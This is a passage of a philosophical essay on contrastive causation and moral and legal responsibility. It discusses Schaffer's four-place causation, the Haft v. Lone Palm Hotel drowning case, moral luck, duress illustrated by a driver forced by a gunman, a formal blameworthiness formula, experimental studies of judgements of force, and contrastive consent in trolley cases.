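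The real disagreement is about the last row. Pruss relies on something like this inference to defend the Principle of Sufficient Reason, which holds that every truth that could have been false has an explanation. If the free choices for which people are responsible have explanations, including contrastive ones, he finds it implausible that other free choices lack them. The luck argument uses the same inference to conclude that people are not responsible for undetermined choices.

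The inference is plausible if the explanation only has to cite something that moved the agent towards A rather than B. If John had meant to leave the money and a muscle spasm had swept it into his bag, there would be no such explanation, and we wouldn't hold him responsible. In the actual case his need explains why he took it, whether or not his choice was determined. But if the explanation must cite motives that guaranteed the choice, almost everyone who makes a hard decision is excused, even in a deterministic world. Few compatibilists would accept that result, and they have no good reason to require such motives only of libertarians.

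It is still uncomfortable that John is the same man in all hundred replays until he chooses, yet deserves blame in seventy of them and perhaps some credit in thirty. But John could make much the same complaint if his theft had depended on the state of a few synapses.

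## Tracing which outcome the agent caused, rather than which other

People are held responsible for outcomes as well as choices. Suppose John steals money from the poor box that would have paid for a small food parcel, and a family gets no parcel that week. His taking the money rather than leaving it caused the family to get nothing rather than a small parcel, but it did not cause them to get nothing rather than a large one, because there was never enough money for that.

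### Two comparisons in one causal claim

Philosophers usually treat causation as a relation between two events. In *Causal Contextualism*, Schaffer (2012) defends the four-place relation he had proposed in 2005, in which c rather than c* causes e rather than e*. Here c and e are events that happened, and c* and e* are alternatives that did not. Roughly, the claim is true if e* would have happened had c* happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes two simpler versions, one with an alternative only for the effect and one with an alternative only for the cause.

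A train switch shows why Schaffer wants both. The "broken" setting sends the train to disaster, "local" brings the passengers to the station slowly, and "express" brings them there quickly. The operator chooses "local", and the passengers arrive slowly.

| Setting | Outcome | Did the one cause the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Local rather than broken | Slow arrival rather than derailment | Yes |
| Local rather than express | Slow arrival rather than fast arrival | Yes |
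| Local rather than broken | Slow arrival rather than fast arrival | No. "Broken" would not have got them there faster. |
| Local rather than express | Slow arrival rather than derailment | No. They were safe either way. |

"She caused the crash" can hide the same differences. Nora drives home from work at 60 in a 40 zone, comes round a bend and hits a stalled van, breaking the leg of the man inside. At 40 she would still have hit the van, but he would only have been bruised. So her driving at 60 rather than 40 caused a broken leg rather than bruises, but it did not cause a crash rather than no crash. Her driving home rather than staying at work did cause a crash rather than no crash, but there was nothing wrong with driving home. Someone who knows only that Nora was speeding and that she caused the crash may wrongly conclude that her speeding caused it.

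David Lewis thought that "cause" applies to every contributing factor, and that the conversation determines which factors are worth mentioning. If so, it is true but irrelevant that setting the switch to local rather than express caused the passengers to arrive. Schaffer replies that the claim sounds false, not irrelevant. When Kierkegaard's madman keeps repeating "Bang! The earth is round!", his remark is irrelevant, but nobody is tempted to deny it. People readily deny that the choice of local over express caused the arrival, and adding "I don't mean it was the only factor" doesn't make the claim more acceptable. Schaffer's reply is convincing when the speaker states the comparison, but less so when a forest ranger denies that oxygen caused a fire, since the ranger would probably admit, if pressed, that oxygen played a part.

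According to Weber and De Bal, Schaffer's 2005 paper uses contrasts to solve five paradoxes, which simple cases can illustrate:

- Absences: it is puzzling how a gardener's not watering the flowers, which seems to be nothing at all, could kill them. On a contrastive reading, what he did instead, such as sleeping rather than watering them, caused them to die rather than live.
- Fragility: nobody has to decide whether a patient who dies on Tuesday would have died "the same death" on Monday. A drug can cause death on Tuesday rather than Monday without causing death rather than recovery.
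- Extensionality: John McEnroe's tension caused him to serve awkwardly but did not cause him to serve, although there was only one serve. It caused an awkward serve rather than a graceful one.
- Transitivity: choosing local over express made the train slow, and arriving slowly rather than derailing kept the passengers alive. It doesn't follow that choosing local over express kept them alive, because the alternative to a slow arrival has changed.
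- Selection: forest rangers cite lightning as the cause of a fire, while visitors from Venus, in Hilary Putnam's example, cite the oxygen in our atmosphere. The visitors are comparing our air with air that has no oxygen, and the rangers are not.

The solution for absences is incomplete. If the Queen of England had watered the flowers, they would have lived, so her doing something else rather than watering them passes the test, just as the gardener's sleeping does. The gardener differs from her in that watering the flowers was his job.

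### Lawful conduct as the comparison

In a negligence case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's breach of duty. Taken literally, this test is incomplete because it leaves open what the defendant would have done instead. Nora could have avoided driving at 60 by driving at 40, driving at 80 or staying at work. In *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, Schaffer (2011) argues that lawyers implicitly replace the breach with lawful conduct and the damage with a better outcome for the plaintiff, then ask whether the lawful conduct would have led to the better outcome.

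In Nora's case, the lawful alternative is driving home at 40, and the better outcome is bruises. If legal responsibility for damage depends on causing it, her responsibility also depends on comparing what she did with the lawful alternative, and the broken leg with the bruises. She is then legally responsible for the broken leg rather than the bruises, and should pay for the difference between them.

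Omissions fit the same pattern. Michael Moore denies that they are causes because he thinks an absence cannot cause anything, while H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré count them as ways of describing how things actually were. Schaffer's wording lets a court ask what would have happened if the defendant had done her duty, without first settling that dispute. It also excludes the Queen, who had no duty to water the flowers. But Moore could accept the wording and say that it states a non-causal condition of liability.

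### The drownings at the Lone Palm Hotel

The method is hard to apply when the defendant could have obeyed the law in more than one way. *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a California Supreme Court case, arose after Morris Haft and his five-year-old son Mark drowned in a Palm Springs motel pool in June 1961. A guest had seen them playing on rubber rafts and found them at the bottom of the deep end more than half an hour later, but nobody saw what happened in between.

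Under the state's Health and Safety Code, the motel had to provide a lifeguard or put up a sign saying there was none. It had done neither, so it was negligent as a matter of law. But for the motel to be liable, the family also had to show that the breach caused the deaths. The jury found for the motel.

The connection depends on which lawful alternative we choose:

1. Did running the pool with neither, rather than with a lifeguard, cause the Hafts to drown rather than survive? Very probably, since an attentive lifeguard would have been watching the only two people in the water.
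2. Did running it with neither, rather than with a sign, cause them to drown rather than survive? Perhaps not. The motel argued that anyone could see there was no lifeguard, so a sign would have changed nothing.

Justice Tobriner, writing for a unanimous court, chose the lifeguard. He read the statute as making lifeguard service the main duty and the sign a substitute that some owners could use. An owner who had provided neither could not limit its liability by pointing to the cheaper duty it had also ignored. Tobriner added that a sign is useful even when the danger is obvious, because it keeps reminding weak swimmers of it. But a bereaved family could rarely prove that a sign would have kept someone out of the water.

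That left the question of whether a lifeguard would have saved them. A lifeguard would also have been a witness, so the motel's breach had removed the best evidence of whether that breach caused the deaths. Tobriner therefore shifted the burden of proof. Once the family had shown that a competent lifeguard would probably have prevented the deaths, the motel had to show that its failure did not cause them. He sent the case back for a new trial.

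The motel had also neglected other safety rules, with no twelve-foot life pole and no emergency telephone numbers by the pool. Each of these omissions needs its own comparison. They look weaker as causes, because by the time anyone noticed the Hafts, a pole or a faster call would probably have come too late.

Gilboa (2019), in *Multiple Reasonable Behaviors Cases*, calls this problem causal underdetermination. The but-for test gives contradictory results because the defendant had two lawful alternatives. Civil courts generally require a probability above 50% that the lawful alternative would have prevented the harm. Suppose a lifeguard would have had an 80% chance of saving the Hafts and a sign only a 10% chance. The motel then caused the deaths if its conduct is compared with providing a lifeguard, but not if it is compared with posting a sign. Gilboa argues that courts tend to mistake such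 conflicts for a lack of causation, which lets negligent defendants avoid liability by choosing a convenient alternative afterwards. One of her solutions is to aggregate the alternatives, but if the two in this example are weighted equally, the combined chance is 45% and the motel is still not liable.

If the question were what this motel would in fact have done to comply, the family would probably lose, because signs are cheap and the motel would probably have put one up. Tobriner's choice was therefore a decision about which duty the motel should answer for, not a prediction about the motel.

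According to *Causation and contrast classes* (Northcott 2008), causation is well defined only if all or none of the alternatives to the cause are suitably related to the alternatives to the effect. Suppose a lifeguard would have saved the Hafts and a sign would not. Northcott would then regard the question "did the motel's breach cause the deaths?" as defective, because it has no definite answer until someone specifies whether the breach is being compared with providing a lifeguard or with posting a sign.

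Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, argues that what counts as a cause in fact is partly a legal question, and proposes a contrastive account to separate the legal questions from the factual ones. In the Haft case, lawyers must decide whether to compare the motel's conduct with providing a lifeguard or with posting a sign. What a lifeguard would have achieved is a factual question about swimming, attention and distance.

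Some legal realists would see more morality than this in the verdict. According to *Proximate Cause Explained*, they think that judges who call someone's conduct the "proximate cause" of a harm are just holding that person legally responsible for it. Tobriner's choice of the lifeguard does reflect a view about who should bear the loss. But the causal question was not merely a moral one, because evidence that no lifeguard could have reached the Hafts in time would still have helped the motel.

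### When the harm would have happened anyway

Wright, in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, separates causation from the comparison with lawful conduct. On this view, a wrongful act can contribute to harm even if the harm would have happened anyway. A separate rule limits damages when the victim would have suffered the same loss if no one had acted wrongfully.

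A case involving two careless hunters supports Wright. They fire at the same moment and both hit a third man, and either shot alone would have killed him. If either had held his fire, the man would still have died, so by Schaffer's rough test, neither hunter's shooting rather than holding fire caused the man to die rather than live. Adding more contrasts doesn't help, because this is already the comparison we care about. Wright can say that both shots contributed, and that the limitation doesn't apply because the man would have lived if nobody had been careless. A contrastivist needs a better test, or must compare both hunters shooting with both holding fire.

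Contrasts also don't tell us how to divide responsibility among several causes. The motel blamed Mr Haft's own alleged carelessness, and Tobriner replied that lifeguards are there partly to protect careless swimmers. Both the carelessness and the missing lifeguard may have made the difference between life and death. Kaiserman (2016) argues in *Cause and Context* that events can contribute to a causing of an effect to different degrees, and that a defendant should be liable only to the degree that his wrongdoing contributed.

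### Schaffer's doubts

Schaffer still defends contrastive causation in his 2012 paper, but admits that he cannot explain how ordinary sentences express it. When someone says "the switch caused the passengers to arrive", something has to supply two missing alternatives. He thinks the question under discussion can supply the one alternative that a knowledge claim needs, but a causal claim needs two, and the question may supply neither. For example, if a king eats some soup and dies, and his courtiers ask whether there is a connection, they take both events for granted.

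Schaffer suggests that causal claims might always raise the double question "What happened, and why?", but he has no independent evidence that they do. The word "cause" also doesn't behave like "I", whose reference changes with the speaker, and it doesn't pass a standard test for hidden variables. He is left with three plausible claims that cannot all be true: the context-sensitivity of causal claims comes either from their meaning or from the pragmatics of conversation; it doesn't come from pragmatics; and it doesn't come from their meaning. He hopes to reject the last one.

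These doubts matter less when a speaker states both comparisons or a statute supplies one, but they weaken the argument from ordinary causal talk to the four-place relation. In *Contextual causal dependence and causal contrastivism*, Céspedes and Baumann (2022) base their defense of contrastivism on a contextualism they think is also compatible with two-place causation. If they are right, someone can state the comparisons in Nora's case without holding that causation is a four-place relation.

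### Luck in how things turn out

Two equally drunk people drive home from a party. A child runs out in front of one of them, and he kills her. The other meets nobody. Most of us blame the first driver more, although neither driver controlled whether a child ran out. This is the problem of moral luck. Unlike the luck argument about undetermined choices, it arises even if both drivers fully controlled their decisions to drive.

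In a 2012 essay, Julia Driver holds that nobody is simply lucky or unlucky. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a patient may be lucky to survive a serious illness rather than die of it, but not lucky to survive it rather than never fall ill. Baumann describes a lottery winner who is lucky to have won a million rather than nothing. She may still be unlucky to have won it rather than inherited ten million from her grandfather, if she could inherit only if she owned less than a million.

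The driver who killed the child was unlucky to hit someone rather than get home without incident. But it was not bad luck that he drove drunk rather than taking a taxi, and the child would have lived if he had taken one. He therefore cannot answer the charge that he should have taken a taxi by saying that he was just unlucky.

However, the same charge applies to the driver who met nobody. If it is the only charge, both deserve equal blame, and the difference most of us see between them disappears. If the death adds to the first driver's blame, it does so through the comparison on which he was unlucky. Driver accepts that outcomes count, and favours a consequentialism on which the actual consequences of our actions determine whether judgements about our responsibility are true. Baumann objects that this seems to reject the problem rather than solve it, since the puzzle was how someone could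 suffer bad luck and still be responsible for the result. Treating luck as contrastive shows which comparison causes the problem, but Driver has to rely on her consequentialism to justify the extra blame.

### Harm and the hundred buttons

Alastair Norcross applies a similar idea to harm. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), he says that an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been if the agent had done "the appropriate alternative", and that the conversation helps determine which alternative is appropriate.

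In his main example, an agent has a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. Button 0 causes a victim no pain, and each higher number causes more, up to agony at 99. If the agent presses nothing, the pain will be slightly worse than at 99. The agent presses 99.

Ben Eggleston prefers a fixed baseline. On his view, an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been if the agent had done nothing, or else had been absent. By either standard, pressing 99 benefits the victim slightly. Eggleston accepts this, but adds that the agent deserves little credit for the benefit and had strong moral reasons to press another button.

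He also objects that Norcross's account lets someone say both that she told the truth yesterday when she called an act harmful and that the act was not harmful. That sounds as odd as saying that an act took place in Colorado yesterday and that it did not take place there. He argues that people think harm depends on what an act did, not on the conversation in which they discuss it.

Norcross replies that the sentence is odd only if we confuse uttering words with making a claim. If I was in another town yesterday and truthfully said "it happened here", I can deny today that it happened here. He adds that such shifts would be rare with "harm", since in almost any conversation a poke in the eye with a sharp stick counts as harmful. Other words, such as "polite" and "sacrilegious", have turned out to depend on context in ways speakers once missed.

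He also directs the charge of misunderstanding at Eggleston by adding a bystander, Back-Up, who would have pressed 0 if the agent had never been there. Pressing 99 now harms the victim compared with the agent's absence, but still benefits her compared with the agent's inactivity. At most one of these baselines can be what "harm" means, so Eggleston must also say that many people misunderstand the word.

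This is a good reply to the charge of semantic error, but Norcross goes too far in saying it would be very hard to imagine a conversation in which pressing 0 wasn't the appropriate alternative. If the victim's friends are discussing whether she was better off because the agent touched the panel at all, they would naturally compare pressing 99 with pressing nothing.

We can avoid the dispute by stating both comparisons. In the original case, pressing 99 rather than 0 caused agony rather than no pain, and pressing 99 rather than pressing nothing caused slightly less agony rather than slightly more. Norcross thinks that once we know the results of every option, calling the act a harm or a benefit adds nothing fundamental to its moral assessment.

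### Why causing an outcome is not enough

Even a complete causal claim does not establish moral responsibility. If the buttons had been unlabelled, the agent would still have caused agony rather than no pain, but she would have had no way of knowing it. If someone had jammed every button below 99, pressing 0 would still have spared the victim, but the agent would not have been free to press it. And if pressing 0 would also have set off a bomb in a crowded station, she might have had a decisive reason not to press it.

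What an agent knows can concern a different comparison from what she controls or what she causes. Imagine that only buttons 98 and 99 have labels, and the agent has no idea what the others do. She presses 99 out of spite. She causes agony rather than no pain, but she knows only that 98 would hurt slightly less. As far as her knowledge goes, she is responsible for the pain of 99 rather than the pain of 98, and that difference is a tiny part of what she caused.

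## Judging agents who act under threat or in an emergency

Unlike the agent with the hundred buttons, someone who does harm under a threat or in an emergency acts under pressure. He will often say "I had no choice", even though he did choose, from a set of bad options. Aristotle discusses such a case in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he asks whether a captain who throws his cargo into the sea to keep his ship from sinking in a storm does so voluntarily.

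### Is a mixed action two comparisons?

Aristotle calls actions like the captain's "mixed". The act looks involuntary because nobody throws cargo away for its own sake, but any sensible person would do it to save himself and his crew. Phillips and Knobe (2009) report in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom* that Aristotle considered such cases intermediate, but closer to free action than to action under constraint.

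Aristotle calls it a mixed action when a captain throws cargo overboard in a storm to save his ship. Contrastivists can describe this action with two unmixed claims. The captain willingly lost the cargo rather than the ship, but he did not willingly lose the cargo rather than bring it safely home, because the storm had removed that option. Aristotle gives this reading some encouragement when he says that it is sometimes hard to decide what we should choose in return for what.

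Aristotle doesn't need a narrower contrast class, though. He distinguishes a kind of act considered in the abstract, which nobody would choose, from a particular act at a particular moment, which the captain did choose. At that moment the captain could lighten the ship or let it sink. We can conclude that he did the best he could using a theory based only on the alternatives available to him.

The case is more useful to contrastivists if the captain has more than one thing to throw. Suppose the hold contains a merchant's silk and the captain's own timber, and throwing either overboard would save the ship. The captain throws out the silk to protect his own profit. He can justify throwing something overboard rather than nothing by citing the storm, but that doesn't answer the merchant's question of why he threw the silk rather than the timber.

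Morgareidge, in *Dispersing Responsibility*, says that Aristotle's mariner is responsible for his action, "but so is the storm". That seems right about causes, but the merchant also needs to know which cause explains which part of the loss. The storm explains why the captain threw some cargo overboard rather than none, and his greed explains why he threw silk rather than timber.

### The forced driver in full

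The example of the driver forced to help a gunman escape is invented, so we can stipulate whatever the verdict depends on. The gunman climbs into a stranger's car outside a bank and threatens to shoot unless the driver gets him away. One of the two streets out of the square is full of shoppers. The other is empty, but bumpy and a minute slower. The gunman doesn't care which they take, and the driver, who lives nearby, knows what both are like. He takes the crowded street and hits a pedestrian, breaking her arm.

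Suppose the pedestrian complains that the driver should have refused to drive. Saving his own life was a strong reason to drive rather than refuse, and the gunman was coercing him. His driving off rather than refusing did cause the pedestrian to break her arm, but the threat excuses him.

Suppose she complains instead that he should have taken the empty street. The threat gave him no reason to take one street rather than the other, since either would have kept him alive, and the shoppers were a strong reason to take the empty one. The gunman did not prevent him from doing so. He knew about the crowd, and he would not have hit her if he had taken the empty street. So he has to answer for taking the crowded street rather than the empty one.

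The gun might still have affected his choice of street indirectly. A terrified man with two seconds to decide may follow the car in front without thinking about who is on the pavement. If that happened, he has an excuse for his choice of street too, but the threat alone doesn't establish it. That takes separate evidence, such as how long he had to decide and whether he was thinking clearly enough to stop at the lights.

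The content of the threat also matters. If the gunman had ordered the driver to take the crowded street, taking the empty one would have been as dangerous for him as refusing to drive, and he would have had the same excuse against both complaints. In general, a threat excuses someone only for not taking the alternatives that would bring on the threatened harm.

### A formula for blame relative to an alternative

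In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose a formula that separates the pedestrian's two complaints. It measures how blameworthy an act a is for a bad outcome φ, relative to one alternative a′.

We start by finding how much more likely the act made the outcome than the alternative would have:

δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′))

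If the alternative was just as likely to lead to the outcome, or more likely, δ is zero and the agent gets no blame on that comparison. Otherwise we reduce δ if the alternative would have cost the agent more than what he did:

degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

Here c is the expected cost of an act, which may include effort, time, distress or death. N is a number greater than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the less the costs count. A remark after the definition mistakenly reverses the two costs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show why this reduction is needed with the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and certain to live if Bob sacrificed himself, so δ is 1, yet we don't normally blame Bob. If the cost of his death is close to N, the formula gives him a degree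 of blameworthiness close to zero.

Suppose the driver has a 30% chance of injuring someone on the crowded street, a 5% chance on the empty one, and no chance if he refuses. The cost to him is 0 for the crowded street, 1 for the empty street and 90 for refusing, and N is 100. The table adds two variations. In one, he takes the empty street. In the other, the gunman orders him to take the crowded street, so the cost of disobeying is 90.

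| What the driver does | Alternative | δ | Fraction left after costs | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the crowded street | Refusing | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Takes the crowded street | The empty street | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.2475 |
| Takes the empty street | Refusing | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.0055 |
| Takes the crowded street under orders | The empty street | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

An agent's overall degree of blameworthiness for an outcome is his highest degree relative to any alternative. The driver's is therefore 0.2475, which is his degree relative to taking the empty street. If he had taken the empty street, his overall degree would have been 0.0055, which is 45 times smaller. If the gunman had ordered him down the crowded street, it would have been 0.03.

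These results match the informal verdicts, but they depend heavily on N. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. If N is 1,000, the driver's degree is 0.273 relative to refusing and about 0.25 relative to the empty street, so his worst failing becomes that he didn't refuse. The switch happens when N passes 535. The formula doesn't settle whether people should face death rather than impose a 30% risk of injury on others, because someone who thinks they should can express that opinion by choosing a large N, and someone who disagrees can choose a small one.

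Taking the highest degree also loses information. Compare the driver with a joyrider who takes the same crowded street for fun, when he could have stayed at home without losing anything. The joyrider's overall degree is 0.30, not much higher than the driver's 0.2475. Most people would blame him much more, presumably because he has no excuse for being on the road. The pedestrian can make both complaints against the joyrider but only one against the driver.

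The probabilities can be the ones the agent should have had, rather than the agent's own. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings gives it to a patient with a heart condition, and it kills the patient. They would use the probabilities the doctor should have had. Likewise, the driver can't lower his score by saying that he never thought about the shoppers, unless his panic made this oversight reasonable.

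Finally, the formula deals with one outcome at a time. Under it, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one is fully blameworthy for the one death, though he may well have done the right thing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and use a separate account of intention to explain why the death was an unintended side effect.

Their account of intention has its own difficulty with threats at gunpoint. They hold that nobody intends an act that was his only option, so whether a man with a gun to his head intends what he does depends on whether dying counts as an option. This affects whether the driver intended to drive off, but not whether he intended to take one street rather than the other, because he had two streets to choose from whether or not refusing counts as an option.

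### Accounts of duress that do without contrasts

Many philosophers and lawyers explain duress without mentioning contrast classes. On one account, which develops an idea of H. L. A. Hart's, people are excused if they had no fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. Unlike contrastivism, this account explains why being threatened with a gun is an excuse: it would be unfair to demand that the driver choose death. It also seems to give the right verdict on his choice of street, since he had a fair opportunity to take the empty one.

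That verdict depends on which wrong we have in mind. He had a fair opportunity to avoid putting the public at more risk than he needed to, but not to avoid putting them at risk at all, because even the empty street carried a 5% risk. The words "more than he needed to" again compare what he did with taking the empty street.

Another account, which lawyers often discuss as necessity, appeals to the lesser evil. An act that would normally be wrong is justified if it prevents a greater harm than it causes and no less harmful act would prevent that harm. On this view the driver was right to drive off if he took the empty street, because a 5% chance of injuring somebody is a lesser evil than his almost certain death. Taking the crowded street was not justified, because a safer route was open.

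This account explains the case using only the driver's available alternatives. If driving was the right thing to do, he may have been fully responsible for driving rather than refusing, and deserve no blame because he chose well. Contrastive talk encourages the mistake of saying that he wasn't responsible. Aristotle notes that people sometimes receive praise for mixed actions, and a captain who gives up his own cargo to save his crew is probably responsible for doing so.

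An excuse, unlike a justification, concedes that the act was wrong. Suppose a gunman tells a driver to run over two people or die, and the driver runs them over. Two deaths are not a lesser evil than one, so he has no justification, but some people would still excuse him. A contrastivist who says only that we shouldn't blame him for obeying rather than refusing has not told us whether he was justified or only excused. The difference matters to the victims' families and to anyone who could have stopped him.

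Perhaps threats reduce responsibility by degrees. Michael Corrado, in an article in the *San Diego Law Review*, suggests that the more aversive an agent's alternatives are, the less responsible she is, or at least the less we want to punish her. This works well for a bank clerk who must hand over the money or be shot. But the driver has one very aversive alternative and one that is only bumpy. If we average their aversiveness scores of 90 and 1, we get 45.5, which suggests cutting his responsibility almost in half. If we use only the milder alternative, we hardly reduce his responsibility, which is unfair to him if the complaint is that he drove off at all. No single figure is right for both that complaint and the complaint that he didn't choose the milder alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula is in effect a version of Corrado's account that calculates a separate figure for each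 alternative.

So the contrastive account adds little to our understanding of why threats excuse people, but it does give us a way to say how far the excuse extends, which matters once the agent has more than two options. Defenders of the other accounts can make the same comparisons, and the driver's case gives them a good reason to. They can do so without agreeing that responsibility itself is a three-place relation that includes alternatives, much as someone can list what Al could and couldn't do without accepting that freedom is contrastive.

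### When people say that someone was forced

Phillips and Knobe found that moral judgement influences whether we think someone was under constraint, whereas all these accounts seem to assume that we first find out whether he was and then decide whether to blame him. They asked 52 people in a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina, about a captain whose ship would sink in a storm unless he made it lighter. In one version, the only way to do this was to throw his wife's expensive cargo overboard. In the other, it was to throw his wife overboard. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), average agreement that the captain "was forced" to do it was 4.6 for the cargo and 1.9 for the wife.

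A captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm seems forced to do it, but one who throws his wife overboard in an equally bad storm does not. Phillips and Knobe explain this difference by what people think of the alternative. An act seems free to the extent that some other option seems open, and an option seems closed when it is bad enough. Letting the ship sink to save some cargo is hardly worth considering, so the captain seems to have had no choice. Refusing to drown his wife is plainly right, so that option seems open to him, whatever the consequences. Aristotle similarly thought that there are some extreme acts nobody can be forced to do, and that we should die rather than do them.

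The participants may have imagined different options in the two versions. A captain who needs to lose the weight of one person could throw the furniture overboard or jump off himself. It is also unclear from the story whether his wife would have survived if he had done nothing. If she would have gone down with the ship, the formula assigns the captain no blame for her death, since δ is zero, but participants rated his morality at only 2.4 out of 7.

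Two studies about a hospital avoid some of these problems. The chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug, and the hospital's rules require the doctor to obey. In one version, the doctor dislikes the patient and knows the drug will cure her. In the other, the doctor likes the patient and knows it will kill her. In the first study, 56 participants rated their agreement that the doctor was forced to prescribe the drug, and the average was 4.9 when the patient recovered and 2.9 when she died. Another 60 people rated their agreement that the doctor "did not really have the option" of not prescribing it, and the averages were 5.5 and 2.9. The order and the rule were the same in both versions, but the doctor's feelings about the patient differed.

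These results should worry anyone who uses "he wasn't forced" as a premise. If we say the doctor wasn't forced because refusing would have been right, we have already made a moral judgement, so we can't treat the absence of force as a neutral fact that supports blaming him. It is safer to state what harm refusing would have led to, and then argue about whether he should have accepted it.

In *The paradox of moral focus*, Young and Phillips (2011) used a version of the story in which the captain orders a sailor to throw either cargo or passengers overboard, and the sailor obeys. They asked some of their 120 online participants whether the captain forced the sailor to do it, and others whether the sailor was forced to do it. The wording made no clear difference for the cargo, but for the passengers, people were strangely more willing to say that the captain forced the sailor than that the sailor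 was forced. A similar story about soldiers who torture prisoners gave averages of 5.54 for "the commander forced his soldiers" and 4.53 for "the soldiers were forced", again out of 7.

If the captain forced the sailor, then the sailor was forced, so the two groups can't both be right if they meant the same thing by "forced". No one contradicted themselves, because each person answered only one of the questions. Young and Phillips think that each question directs attention to one person, and that people adjust their answers to support blaming that person. In another of their experiments, everyone answered the question about the captain, but the story presented the storm as either the captain's problem or the sailor's. The average answer was 5.11 when the story focused on the captain and 3.96 when it focused on the sailor.

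A contrastivist can offer a more charitable explanation. People asked about the captain may compare his giving the order with his giving no order, while people asked about the sailor may compare the sailor's obeying with his refusing. The captain made a great difference to what the sailor did, and the sailor could have refused, so both groups may be right. Researchers could easily test this by adding "rather than disobey" to both questions. If people still gave different answers, the explanation would fail.

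With a new group of participants, Young and Phillips found that people were also reluctant to accept the weather as an excuse for wrongdoing. Average agreement that the storm forced the captain or the sailor to act was 5.39 when cargo was thrown overboard and 2.83 when passengers were. Participants weren't trying to blame the storm, so their answers seem to reflect a judgement about what people should do in a storm, however bad it is.

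In all these experiments the act changed along with the alternatives, so it's hard to tell which affected the answers. In *It's not what you did, it's what you could have done*, Bernhard, LeBaron and Phillips (2021) kept the act the same and changed only the alternatives. Participants read about a contestant on a television show who is about to spend a month on a desert island and must give up one of three items. He gives up a ring. For some participants, the other items were a stuffed animal and an axe, so he could just as sensibly have given up the stuffed animal. For others, they were an axe and a fishing pole. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement that he "had to" give up the ring was 72 in the first group and 96 in the second.

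This is the clearest evidence that judgements of this kind depend on how acceptable the alternatives are. But the choice was trivial, and "had to" may have meant little more than "would have been silly not to". An attempt to get the same result with alternatives that were odd rather than foolish failed. In one story, a bodybuilder lifts weights on a machine that sometimes jams. His alternatives are rusty dumbbells and a bag of dog food in one version, and only things like dog food and jugs of water in the other. Across several such stories, average agreement that the person had to do what he did was about 31 and 32 for the two versions in one sample, and 34 and 31 in a larger one. Participants who found the alternatives more unusual agreed more strongly, but this is only a correlation.

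When Bernhard and colleagues retested the captain and doctor cases with 203 new participants, average agreement that the agent had to do it was 85 for the acceptable acts and 36 for the wrongful ones. How unusual it would have been to do something else predicted the answers better than how good an idea it would have been. In *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, Phillips, Luguri and Knobe attribute such effects on judgements of freedom, causation and intention to differences in which alternatives seem relevant.

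This research supports contrastivism only up to a point. It indicates that people think about alternatives when they decide whether someone was forced, which every theory of duress would predict. Contrastivism's distinctive prediction is that the same person will give different answers about the same agent in the same situation when the stated comparison changes. None of these experiments tested that prediction. To test it, researchers would have to tell people about the driver and ask whether the gunman forced him to take the crowded street rather than refuse, and then whether the gunman forced him to take it rather than the empty one. It would be surprising if the answers were the same.

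### Consenting to one harm rather than another

The pedestrian complains after the accident. Sometimes the person at risk can state a comparison beforehand, and this may change what others are allowed to do to her.

Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, considers a case in which Badguy threatens to beat up Goodguy. If Goodguy pays Badguy to leave him alone, his consent is invalid and Badguy has no right to the money. But if Goodguy hires a bodyguard, the bodyguard is entitled to his fee, even though the same threat led Goodguy to pay it. To explain the difference, Enoch proposes that people consent to one thing rather than another, and that the relevant comparison depends on what the parties were already entitled to. Goodguy was entitled to be safe from Badguy without paying, so paying him rather than taking a beating is not a fair exchange, but he was not entitled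 to a bodyguard's services for free.

Enoch also points out that Goodguy might be proud of having paid Badguy, if that was the safest option for everyone. It makes sense to be proud only of something you are in some way responsible for. A contrastivist can say that Goodguy is responsible for paying rather than fighting, and still deny that he validly consented to pay rather than keep his money.

Pummer (2022), in *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility*, applies the idea to an emergency. A runaway trolley is about to kill five strangers, and you can save them only by harming a bystander. Consider three versions:

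- You can turn the trolley onto her, which will kill her. Most people think that you may.
- You can hurl her at the trolley, which will paralyse her. Most people think that you may not, because you would be using her body to stop it.
- You can do either. Now most people think that you may hurl her, and that you may not turn the trolley onto her.

It is puzzling that hurling her becomes permissible just because you could also do something worse to her. Frances Kamm, who discovered the puzzle, calls this secondary permissibility.

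Pummer's explanation is that we expect the bystander to say something like "Don't harm me, but if you're going to harm me one way or the other, hurl me." This is not consent to being hurled, so she can still complain that you harmed her, but not that you hurled her rather than turning the trolley onto her. Pummer compares her to a homeowner who tells you not to come in, but to take your shoes off if you do. If you go in wearing socks, you are still trespassing, but the homeowner can't also complain about your shoes.

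Such limited consent can make hurling permissible only because turning the trolley was already permissible. The five lives at stake were enough to justify killing the bystander as a side effect. Once she has given up her special objection to being used, they are also enough to justify paralysing her, and since that harms her less, you may no longer kill her. By contrast, if a murderer is deciding whether to freeze or burn his victim, and she says she would rather freeze, he has a duty to freeze her rather than burn her, but he still may not do either.

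Suppose the bystander is indifferent between death and paralysis, and declares that you may not hurl her rather than turn the trolley. Pummer concludes, controversially, that you may not hurl her but may turn the trolley and kill her. He makes an exception if turning it would also kill someone else. If the choice were hers, she would then have a duty to accept paralysis rather than let the other person die, so you may hurl her whatever she says.

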